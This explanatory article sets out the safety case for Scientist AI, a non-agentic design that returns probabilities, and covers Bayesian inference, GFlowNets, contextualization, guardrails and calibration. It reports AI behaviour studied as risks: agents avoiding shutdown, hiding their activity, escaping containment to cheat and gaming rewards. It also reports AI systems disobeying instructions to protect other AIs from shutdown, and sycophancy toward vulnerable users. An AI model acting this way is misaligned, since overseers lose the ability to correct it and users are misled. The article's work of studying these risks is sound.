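# The safety case for Scientist AI: what sampling, the aim of truth and the absence of goals each contribute

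## What Scientist AI is and what its authors claim for its safety

Scientist AI is a proposed design for a powerful artificial intelligence that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the design. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded soon afterwards, is developing the system. A user would ask the system a question and get back a probability. Its intended uses are to speed up scientific research, to check the actions that other AI systems propose before those actions take effect, and to help researchers work out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. Nobody has yet built the full system, so the case for its safety is an argument about a design.

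### Why the authors want an AI without goals

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals, such as a program that writes code, runs it and fixes what fails. Developers often train agents by reward maximization, the standard form of reinforcement learning. A person or a program scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system toward the behaviour expected to earn the largest total score in future. Bengio and colleagues think this is dangerous because training for a high score may not produce the agent its designers intended. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or reward the right thing and get an agent that has learned something else. In a well-known experiment, a video-game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin at the end of a level, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level anyway. A capable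 enough agent could also take over the mechanism that hands out the reward. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly that can take the fish.

An agent that plans to keep receiving rewards has reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and hide what it is doing, for almost any original goal, and these problems get worse as it becomes more capable. The authors think that training a system to imitate human text doesn't avoid them, because people are agents too and the system may pick up their drives along with their language. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cited recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. The 2025 paper claims that loss of control requires three ingredients of agency: intelligence, affordances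 (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (favouring some outcomes in the world over others and acting accordingly). Scientist AI, the proposed remedy, keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to giving probabilities, and is intended to have no goal-directedness.

### Four Bayesian terms

The probability that Scientist AI ought to return has an exact definition, and it takes four terms from Bayesian statistics. The *prior* is the weight that a theory $T$ carries before any data come in. The authors want a prior that favours simplicity, so that the weight halves with each extra bit it takes to write the theory down:

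$$P(T) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The *likelihood* measures fit. It is the probability that the theory gives to the data $D$ that actually turned up:

$$P(D \mid T)$$

Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that the weights of all the theories add up to one, and the result is the *posterior*, the probability that each theory deserves once the data are in:

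$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) borrows a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball dropped in Montreal fits this theory about as well as it fits ordinary gravity, so observing it hardly changes the posterior. But measurements show that objects fall slightly faster near the poles than at the equator. Ordinary gravity on a spinning, slightly flattened planet predicts this difference and a flat slab accelerating upward at a single rate does not, so the measurements shift nearly all the weight to gravity.

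The *posterior predictive* turns weighted theories into an answer. For a question $X$ and a candidate answer $Y$, it averages what every theory predicts, each weighted by its posterior:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

This form assumes that the question is not itself evidence for or against a theory. An example in the 2025 paper shows why averaging matters for safety. Two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a certain action will do harm. To use invented numbers, if each explanation has a posterior of 0.5, and one gives harm a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.001, the posterior predictive is about 0.45, and any sensible safety check would stop the action. A system that had settled on the second explanation would report 0.001 and let the action through.

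No computer can run through every possible theory, so both versions of the design approximate these quantities with neural networks.

### The 2025 design, and one question through the 2026 design

The 2025 version of the system has two parts. A *world model* generates theories made of statements linked by cause and effect, and the distribution of these theories should match the posterior. An *inference machine* takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, which should match the posterior predictive. Bengio and colleagues justify the split by comparison with Go, whose rules fit on a page even though playing it well takes a large neural network. If the world is like that, a modest amount of real data might be enough to identify good theories, which could then generate enough synthetic data to train the inference machine.

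The 2026 version keeps this division of labour but renames the two components and adds stages before and after them. The *Predictor* now gives the probabilities and the *Explainer* proposes the hypotheses. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from earlier that year, calls them the "estimator" and the "generator". Suppose a user asks whether the Earth really is accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared.

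Before training, a step called *contextualization* rewrites the raw text so that "source S said X" stays apart from "X is true". For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society enters the data as a record that the Society's list of frequently asked questions stated it in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations that someone has run, and proven statements are written as plain facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement when rewritten as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if the internet filled up with text declaring the Earth flat. An ordinary language model would drift toward saying so itself, while a system trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who say it.

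The question then goes to the Predictor as a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and the Predictor returns its estimate of the posterior probability of $y$ given $x$. It can do this in a single pass or use the Explainer, which proposes a few relevant statements, such as that the strength of gravity varies with latitude or that the Society's writers distrust official science. The Explainer only proposes these candidates. The Predictor estimates the probability that each is true, and the system averages over several such sets. Whenever a record reports that somebody claimed something, the possible explanations must include "the claim is true". Without that rule, the Predictor might learn who says what and never estimate who is right. In this case the authors expect a negligible probability, since the Society's claim conflicts with most of the data.

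Ordinary, inspectable code called the *Scaffold* decides what to ask the Predictor and what to release to the user. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor again, this time as the *Guardrail*, to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. An answer about the motion of the Earth would fall well below the threshold.

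Some questions are harder because the answer changes the facts. For example, a published price forecast can move the market it describes, an effect known as *performative prediction*. For such questions, the Scaffold looks for a number that would still be the Predictor's estimate after the market had seen it. There may be several such numbers, or none, and the authors require the Scaffold to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. The 2026 design therefore contains a part that weighs consequences and acts on them, which the authors have put in code that people can read rather than in the network.

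### From proposal to formal case

The February 2025 paper contains no equations, as its authors point out. LawZero followed in June 2025, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it had $40 million from philanthropic backers. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio described the goal as a "completely non-agentic, and memoryless and state-less AI" and compared the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues came out in March 2026. The formal case, with definitions, stated assumptions and a theorem, followed on 2 July 2026, and a further version is dated 14 July.

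Much less has been done on the engineering side. The July paper lists requirements for a contextualization method but does not supply a finished one. The long-term plan relies on training the Predictor from scratch to keep out human-like drives, so the Predictor cannot start from an existing language model, which would be cheaper. As of the 2025 paper, techniques for sampling theories in proportion to their posterior probability had worked only in specialised domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The main assumptions about meaning and calibration have yet to be tested. In late November 2026, the papers on LawZero's *Research* page included an experiment on whether existing language models detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but none presented a trained Scientist AI.

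In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also proposed a stopgap in case dangerous agents arrived early: fine-tuning an existing leading model into a guardrail that generates explanations and estimates risks. They expected weaker assurances from it than from the full design. The safety arguments for the full design do not carry over to the stopgap, because it starts from a model that learned by imitating people.

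Even for the full design, the formal case covers only one danger, a Predictor that turns out misaligned on its own. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between Predictors.

### Five claims about safety

The authors make at least five separate claims about the system's safety, though they often speak of it as one thing. An argument that supports one claim may not support another.

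Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI is honest, meaning that it reports its best estimate and does not shape its answers to achieve a goal. Their 2026 paper defines "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", where *calibrated* means, for example, that about 70 percent of the statements the system gives a 70 percent probability turn out to be true. Such a system can still be wrong, because it will accurately report a mistaken posterior if the data are misleading or the prior is bad.

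The caution claim is that the system is not confident where the evidence leaves several theories open. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the advantage of the Bayesian approach is that "it avoids making over-confident predictions". The 2026 paper measures overconfidence by counting the questions on which the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. At one setting, a question counts as a failure if the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 and the posterior is below 0.90, or if the Predictor gives one below 0.05 and the posterior is above 0.10. The authors prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people actually ask.

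A Predictor could give good, careful answers for years and still contain something pursuing a goal of its own. The no-hidden-goals claim is that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. Earlier researchers had considered locking a finished superintelligence in a box and asking it questions. Bengio and colleagues instead propose training the system inside the box, so that it is "highly unlikely to develop preferences at all". Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, given assumptions about how rare such Predictors are and how little training favours them.

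The no-steering claim is that the system does not choose predictions for their effect on the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal case, says that training gives the system "no incentive to influence what happens next". This property of the training is called *consequence-invariance*. The claim is distinct from the one about hidden goals, as the 2025 paper shows with an example. If each of two election forecasts would come true once published, a forecaster who has to publish one of them decides who wins, even without any wishes about the election.

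The last and boldest claim is about scaling. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Scientist AI "becomes safer and more accurate with additional computing power", and cited evidence that present systems become more prone to deception when trained with more. They reason that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that more computing power brings the network closer to it. Computing power cannot supply missing data, though. In the 2026 paper, the authors add that even a perfect match to the posterior is safe only if a guardrail running on the posterior itself would keep the harm within bounds, and they list that condition as a separate assumption.

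### Three properties offered in support

These claims rest on three properties of the design. The system samples or averages over theories instead of picking a single best one. Its training aims at calibrated truth rather than reward, and the prior and the data together determine the target. The system also has no goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the design's main properties "all combine to provide the safety that we seek". Later in the same paper they ask why Scientist AI would not behave like an agent that has learned from rewards in a simulation. Their reply cites together the absence of a reward signal, the several hypotheses held at once, the lack of a persistent state, and the system's ability to answer questions of every kind. By July 2026 the emphasis had changed. LawZero named two design choices that "do the work",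 contextualization and training that never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, and did not include averaging over theories.

That omission would be surprising if averaging were essential, but it makes sense if averaging mainly serves caution. Averaging clearly helps with caution, as the example of the two explanations shows, but it is much less obvious that it helps against a hidden goal or a self-fulfilling forecast. Neither the 2025 paper nor the announcement shows which claims would fail if one property were missing, so that has to be worked out claim by claim.

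## What sampling means in the design

In the papers on Scientist AI, "sampling" means four different things. A system can draw one theory at random in proportion to its posterior probability, so a theory with a probability of 0.6 comes up 60 percent of the time. It can make many such draws and average the theories' predictions. Engineers can also train a neural network to make the draws, so that the system doesn't have to work through every theory for each question. Finally, sampling can refer to the randomness of training itself, which, unlike the other three meanings, doesn't involve the posterior. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different networks, and Bengio and colleagues were referring to this when they wrote in 2026 that training "samples from a very large space of possible Predictors".

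### Three theories and one action

Suppose a guardrail has to judge whether an action would cause harm, and A, B and C are the only theories available. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
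| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.10, and dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors. Weighting each theory's probability of harm by its posterior gives the posterior predictive:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.12$$

Theory C is the least probable of the three, but it supplies three quarters of the estimate. An unlikely theory supplies a disproportionate share whenever it predicts a disaster that more likely theories rule out, and a guardrail exists largely for such cases.

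A single draw, by contrast, lands on A six times in ten, and the system then reports no risk. If the guardrail blocks any action with a harm probability of 0.05 or more, a system that relies on one draw lets this action through 60 percent of the time. Averaging ten draws reduces that to about 27 percent, which is still high because ten draws miss C about a third of the time. With a hundred draws, the figure is about one in a thousand. The caution therefore comes from averaging the draws rather than from drawing theories at random. The average approaches 0.12 as the number of draws grows, whereas a system that always used the most probable theory would always report 0.

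Suppose that engineers train a hundred Predictors on the same data from different random starting points and ask each one about the action. If training goes well, the answers might be 0.11, 0.12 or 0.13. This spread measures how repeatable the training is, not whether A, B or C is right. Bayesian neural networks, an older line of research, do combine the two kinds of uncertainty. They treat the network's own internal settings as the unknown and try to draw whole networks from a posterior. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues distinguished their design from that work. They wanted one network that generates hypotheses about the world, not a distribution over networks.

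### How a network learns to draw theories

Three theories fit in a table, but real problems involve far too many to list. A computer may be able to calculate the prior times the likelihood for any one theory, but turning that product into a posterior means dividing by the sum of the products for all theories, which is infeasible to compute. The traditional workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly between neighbouring theories and spends more time on those with higher products. It can be very slow when the good theories lie far apart with poor ones in between, and each new question needs a new search.

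Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, move the computation into training. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced them in 2021 as a way to propose varied candidate molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example a text word by word or a graph one arrow at a time. Every finished object has a score, and training adjusts the network until its chance of producing an object is proportional to that score, so an object with twice the score should turn up twice as often.

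Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the process to water running through pipes. A quantity $Z$ of water enters at the start, divides at every choice, and should reach each finished object in an amount equal to the object's score. For a route that starts from nothing ($s_0$) and ends with a finished object ($s_n = x$), their condition is:

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

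Here $P_F$ is the probability that the network takes each forward step, and $R(x)$ is the score. For a partly built object, $P_B$ gives the probability of each object that could have come just before it. The equation needs this term because several routes can lead to the same object, as when a network adds the same arrows in a different order.

To see what the condition achieves, add up both sides over every route that leads to $x$. The left side becomes $Z$ times the network's total chance of producing $x$. On the right, the backward probabilities of all these routes sum to one, which leaves $R(x)$. The network therefore produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, and since such probabilities must themselves sum to one, $Z$ is the total of all the scores. Now let the objects be theories and let the score be prior times likelihood:

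$$P_{\text{network}}(T) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} P(T')\,P(D \mid T')} = P(T \mid D)$$

That distribution is the posterior, and nobody has to compute the sum in its denominator, $Z$, because training finds it along with everything else. At each step of training, the network builds an object, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the error, which is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the condition. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if this error is zero on every possible route, the network samples exactly in proportion to the score.

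Suppose the three theories A, B and C are spelled 0, 10 and 11. Each has only one route, so the backward probabilities are all 1. A correctly trained network writes 0 first with probability 0.6, which gives A. Otherwise it writes 1, then adds 0 with probability 0.75 to make B or 1 with probability 0.25 to make C. The three routes therefore have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and multiplying these by a $Z$ of 0.10 gives back the scores.

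The example also shows how training can fail without any sign of failure. If the network never tries the route to C, it can settle on a $Z$ of 0.09 and produce A two thirds of the time and B the rest. The error is then zero on every route it has tried, but the estimated probability of harm drops from 0.12 to 0.033, so the guardrail allows the action. Drawing more theories from this network does not help, because it never produces C.

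Bengio and colleagues recognised the problem in 2025. They compared training to a visually impaired person searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Reasoning and luck would help, but only visiting every spot on the map could guarantee a complete list. Their partial remedy is to give the system all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses to evaluate, so that it would at least consider C if some scientist had already proposed it.

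The literature usually calls the score a "reward", and some papers describe GFlowNets as a form of reinforcement learning, which sounds odd in a safety case that depends on avoiding rewards. When the score is prior times likelihood, however, it depends only on the theory and the data, and nothing that happens after the system releases an answer can change it. But the equation works for any positive score, so a system can sample without aiming at truth. If a developer scored each answer by how much it pleases the user, the network would produce answers in proportion to that score.

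### Experiments with GFlowNets

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a test of the 2025 world model. It describes a GFlowNet trained to sample graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct and possibly causal dependence. The network starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time, and the code rules out any arrow that would close a loop. A graph's score is its prior probability times the likelihood of the data given the graph. Training used detailed balance, an earlier condition that applies to single steps instead of whole routes and leads to the same distribution.

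With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to list them all and compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues did so for 20 randomly generated problems with 100 data points each. The GFlowNet's probabilities for features such as a particular arrow correlated strongly with the exact probabilities. At 20 variables they could no longer list the graphs, so they measured how well the GFlowNet and alternative methods recovered the graph that generated the data. The GFlowNet was competitive with the alternatives.

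The GFlowNet did worse on real data. On 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, its ranking of possible arrows agreed with the accepted graph barely better than chance, scoring 0.541 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, and the accepted graph may itself be incomplete. A further test added data from experiments that had disturbed the cells. The GFlowNet scored 0.700 on this test and a Markov chain method 0.665, while the exact posterior, computed in an earlier study, scored 0.816. The GFlowNet therefore fell well short of exact inference even on a small problem. Deleu and colleagues also warn that the method may run into difficulties as datasets grow, which matters for a system that would learn from as much text as today's language models do.

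*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applied GFlowNets to language models with up to six billion parameters. The simplest experiment asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Reward maximization taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward and evening them out would not have increased it. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost perfectly even. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

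Hu and colleagues then used the method to draw chains of reasoning. Each chain's score is the probability that the original language model gives to the question, the chain and the correct answer together, so the network learns to favour chains that connect the question to the answer. In one test, the model judged whether movie reviews stated facts or opinions. For each review it drew ten chains, gave an answer after each, and took a majority vote, which is a rough version of averaging over theories. After training on 10 labelled examples, it was right 71.4 percent of the time, against 64.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels. With 20 examples, the scores were 81.1 and 69.1 percent. With 50, the method no longer had an advantage, scoring 87.7 percent against 89.7 percent for fine-tuning.

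The gap was larger in arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained models to use a simple calculator on sums with three or four numbers and tested them on sums with five. The GFlowNet-trained model got 40.7 percent right, compared with 12.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 5.6 percent for PPO, a standard reward-maximizing method. The PPO-trained model had learned to produce sequences that earned high rewards but were not valid calls to the calculator.

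These results show that drawing from a whole distribution can improve accuracy when examples are scarce or a score is flawed. They do not show that the probabilities are right. The posterior in these experiments comes from the language model's own probabilities, and Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference without improving the knowledge behind it, so it does not correct miscalibration. Even a network that sampled perfectly would reproduce any errors in those probabilities.

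The 2025 design for Scientist AI has a related weakness. Computing exactly how well a broad theory fits the data is too hard, so Bengio and colleagues expected the inference machine to estimate the likelihoods that the world model needs. Theories that take a lot of computation to use would then tend to lose weight, even if they are true. This is how they explain why the system, like human scientists, would use chemistry for large molecules instead of the equations of quantum physics. But the same effect could lower the weight of a true but complicated theory that predicts an action is dangerous.

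Research has continued on both graphs and language. Tristan Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), develops the work on graphs and calls the method an "ideal fit" for them, since a graph breaks down naturally into arrows. For language models, *GFlowPO* (2026) uses a GFlowNet to search for better prompts. It also lists work from 2025 on mathematics and puzzles, faster training of reasoning models, and finding inputs that make a model misbehave. *FlowRL* (2025) trains models to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximizing reward, and tests them on six sets of mathematics problems. Its sampling has no epistemic target, because the score is a reward for the output rather than a prior times a likelihood.

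*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) draws chains of reasoning about images from a posterior, and claims that such methods "inherently prevent reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in a score. That seems too strong as a general claim about sampling. If a worthless chain has ten times the score of a good one, a perfect GFlowNet will produce it ten times as often. In all these applications to language models, the network draws prompts, attacks or chains of reasoning, whereas the 2025 world model would have to draw theories of how the world works.

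### The safety advantages claimed in 2025

Bengio and colleagues argued for the Bayesian approach mainly by contrasting it with ordinary training. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training scores them equally and doesn't penalize a network for putting all its probability on one of them. GFlowNet training does penalize this, because the network's probability of producing each explanation has to match that explanation's score. This pushes the network to cover all the plausible explanations it finds.

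Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to instructions. Suppose A, B and C are three readings of a safety rule, and an action is almost certainly a violation under C but probably fine under A and B. A system committed only to A would go ahead. Scientist AI would weigh all three and could refuse because one plausible reading forbids the action. The authors call this "a precious advantage" against goal misspecification, the risk that designers fail to say what they want. The protection depends on the guardrail's threshold and on the posterior probability of C. If that posterior were 0.01 instead of 0.1, C would add only 0.009 to the estimated probability of a violation, and the guardrail would need a very low threshold to block the action.

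Averaging should also protect any planner that uses the world model. A planner that searches a single overconfident model tends to pick plans that look excellent only because the model is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call these plans "false treasures". If other plausible theories predict worse results from such a plan, averaging lowers its apparent value.

The approach also matters to the scaling claim. A network that learns by imitating human answers is limited by the supply of those answers, but a GFlowNet can train on any theory it generates, because a computer can score each one. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that only computing power limits how closely it can match the posterior. Their argument depends on an objective with a single correct solution. Sampling is one way to get such an objective, but training a network to output 0.12 directly could also have a single correct solution.

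The authors propose using confidence intervals to account for the errors that remain. If the system estimates a harm probability of 0.04 but the interval reaches 0.08, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 should block the action. They intend the intervals for theories that the network has found but got slightly wrong. It is less clear that an interval would be wide enough when the network has missed a theory altogether.

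### By 2026 the Predictor returns a number

In the 2025 design, one of the two main components existed to sample theories, and the other learned from those samples. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides from October of that year (Bengio, 2025), already described a different design. A single estimate of the posterior would combine fast "system 1" predictions with slower "system 2" reasoning, terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized for intuition and deliberate thought. The slower part would use graphs of unobserved statements that might explain the data.

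In the July 2026 paper, the Predictor does not have to draw samples. If someone asks about the action in the example, it should answer 0.12 directly. The paper makes averaging over theories part of what defines a correct answer, whereas in 2025 it was largely a procedure for the system to approximate. Bengio and colleagues place a prior over causal models of the world and define the correct answer as the posterior probability that follows from it, which takes account of every causal model that the data leave open. The network may reach that answer in any way it learns during training.

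Drawing survives in the Explainer, which samples the statements it proposes. The system then draws each one as true or false, with the probability that the Predictor gives it, and asks for the answer in each case. Averaging over many such draws is a Monte Carlo estimate, the same method as averaging a hundred theories. Suppose that the Explainer proposes the statement "theory C is correct". The Predictor should give this a probability of 0.1. The probability of harm is 0.9 if the statement is true and about 0.033 if it is false, since only A and B then remain. In the long run the average is:

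$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.033 \approx 0.12$$

This matches the direct answer. A perfect Predictor would give the same number either way, whatever statement the Explainer proposed, so the Explainer would add nothing to its accuracy. A real network's instant answers will be imperfect, and breaking a hard question into easier ones can improve them. Bengio and colleagues compare this to judging a mathematical conjecture with the help of a proof sketch. They therefore describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

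That description fits the Explainer's role in answering users' questions better than its role in training. In training, it proposes unobserved statements, and the Predictor learns about them from how well they explain the data. Bengio and colleagues say that ordinary training on observed statements alone would not provide this signal. So the Explainer affects what the Predictor knows as well as how efficiently it answers. The 2026 paper cites the language-model experiments by Hu and colleagues as a parallel for the Explainer, but it does not require the Predictor to be trained with a GFlowNet objective. Other objectives would work if the posterior uniquely minimizes them and they meet the paper's further conditions.

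The safety theorem applies equally to a number that the network returns directly and one that the system computes by averaging over the Explainer's statements. The randomness in the theorem comes from training, and a Predictor that had never sampled a theory could satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

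## Calibrated truth as the training target

Training adjusts a network to push down a number called the loss, and the choice of loss decides what the network ends up computing. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require a loss $J$ that is zero for exactly one Predictor. If $Q$ stands for the Predictor and $P_n$ for the posterior given a fixed dataset of $n$ records, the requirement is:

$$J(P_n) = 0, \qquad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{ for every } Q \neq P_n$$

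The loss therefore reaches zero only when the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question in a fixed and very large family.

Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a formula for $J$. The logarithmic score, a standard tool in statistics, shows how such a loss can work. Take the action from the example with theories A, B and C, which had a harm probability of 0.12. If a computer scores an answer $q$ against outcomes that occur with that probability, the average penalty above the lowest achievable one is:

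$$0.12 \ln\frac{0.12}{q} + 0.88 \ln\frac{0.88}{1-q}$$

This is zero at $q = 0.12$, about 0.19 at $q = 0.01$ and about 0.33 at $q = 0.5$, so training penalises both false reassurance and needless doubt. A loss that only counted correct yes-or-no answers would always favour "no harm", which would be right 88 percent of the time, and the answer would no longer convey the 12 percent chance of harm.

The posterior is not available for direct comparison with the network, so a practical loss has to train the network to match it indirectly, as the GFlowNet condition does.

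Having a single minimum matters for safety as well as accuracy. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that if a question had several equally correct answers, a hidden process inside the network could choose among them at no cost in training. Contradictory questions leave exactly this gap. A conditional probability is a ratio:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)}$$

If $x$ is impossible, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and any answer fits. Someone who asks how likely a flood is, given that the Earth is both flat and round, could get any number. Under the 2025 plan, the guardrail would reject questions whose premise is impossible, or so improbable that the answer becomes numerically unstable.

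### Honest answers that are false

An honest answer, as the safety case for Scientist AI defines it, depends only on the prior, the data and the kinds of theory the system can consider, so unlucky data can make it wrong. Suppose a company runs a small trial of a drug that does nothing, and by luck the treated patients improve. Systems trained on four possible targets would give different answers when asked whether the drug works (the probability is invented).

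| Target | What determines it | Does the drug work? |
|---|---|---|
| What is true | The drug's actual effect | No |
| The posterior | The prior and the trial data | Yes, with probability 0.8 |
| What a human would write | Who is writing, and why | "Yes" in the company's press release, "no" in a rival's |
| What a rater would reward | What the rater likes to read | A confident "yes", if the rater is a hopeful patient |

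The honest answer favors the wrong conclusion because the data do. The training target is the posterior because developers could train directly on the truth only if they already had it. A larger trial would move the posterior toward "no", though the press release might not change. More data will reliably correct the posterior only if the prior gives some weight to a correct theory and the data eventually separate that theory from its rivals. The 2026 paper lists both as requirements.

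Calibration is part of the safety case's definition of honesty, but it is a weaker property than matching the posterior. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. What a model predicts also matters. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model can be well calibrated about what people would write and still produce falsehoods, because people lie and make mistakes.

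Matching the posterior doesn't guarantee calibration either. If the prior gives every new drug an even chance of working but only one in ten does, the answers will be overconfident until data on past drugs correct them. The training target therefore protects better against strategic answers than against miscalibrated ones.

### Epistemic caution

The confident mistakes that Bengio and colleagues count in the 2026 paper have an exact definition. Let $q$ be the Predictor's answer to a question and $p$ the posterior probability. At a chosen level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the question counts as a failure if:

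$$q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ while } \ p < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ while } \ p > \rho$$

A Predictor has *epistemic caution* if, at every level $\rho$, the share of such failures among the questions people ask shrinks to zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior, which makes gaps of more than $\rho/2$ between $q$ and $p$ vanishingly rare. Every failure involves a gap that large, so failures become vanishingly rare too.

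A guardrail against rare disasters needs good results at very small values of the level $\rho$. Suppose the posterior probability of a disaster is 0.09 and the Predictor reports 0.001, which is ninety times too low. This counts as a failure at $\rho = 0.01$ but not at $\rho = 0.1$, because 0.09 is below 0.1.

The measure also averages over ordinary questions, so a Predictor could do well on it and still be overconfident about the few questions that matter most. Bengio and colleagues accept that such questions may exist after any finite amount of training. Caution alone does not make a system useful, since a Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would never fail but would tell users nothing.

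### What imitation and approval teach

Today's language models learn first from what people write and then, in many cases, from what raters reward. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how a model could pick up the goals of the people it imitates. The model could infer from a prompt what sort of person is writing and what that person wants, even if the prompt doesn't mention the goal, and then produce text that pursues that goal. Because the training text covers so many kinds of people, developers cannot anticipate every persona a prompt might bring out.

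Bengio gave a more recent example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. In some experiments, AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown, which is called "peer-preservation". It is hard to see how this would earn a system more reward or help it reach some further goal, but it is a very human thing to do. Bengio therefore thinks that imitation is still a major source of hidden goals. This is an argument by elimination, though, and later training in cooperative behaviour might also contribute.

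Training on approval has a different fault, which researchers call sycophancy. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Bengio and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce dangerous beliefs in psychologically vulnerable users. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a model that tells a user when a meeting is without access to a calendar. It argues that training on human ratings encourages such assertions, because courteous answers get a higher reward whether or not they are true. How far this holds depends on the raters, since a rater who checked the calendar would mark down the invented time.

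The case against imitation is less settled than the case against reward. Fornasiere and colleagues classify a model that only predicts human text as not goal-directed. They think it can easily become goal-directed through reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or the code that developers build around it, and that text sampled from it can show agent-like behaviour because it imitates agents. Michael Cohen, who coauthored both the 2025 and 2026 papers on Scientist AI, also wrote *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* with Marcus Hutter, and the 2026 paper cites it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can guarantee that current approaches will fail, but that even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is unacceptable.

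### From a flat-Earth page to a probability

Contextualization is meant to let the Predictor learn from human text without making that text its training target. Ordinary training on the Flat Earth Society's sentence about upward acceleration would adjust a network to make that sentence more likely. Contextualization instead records that the Society made this statement. This record, called a *communication act*, is true even though the claim is false, so it can serve as an observation.

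The Predictor then has to explain the record. The Explainer proposes hidden statements, one of which must be the claim itself, in the same factual wording the dataset uses for measurements. The Predictor estimates how probable each hidden statement is, and how likely the record would be if the statement were true and if it were false. Training adjusts these estimates together, so the Predictor has to give the claim a probability even though no record states whether it is true.

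If $F$ is the claim and $R$ is the record that someone made it, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the claim is true:

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)}$$

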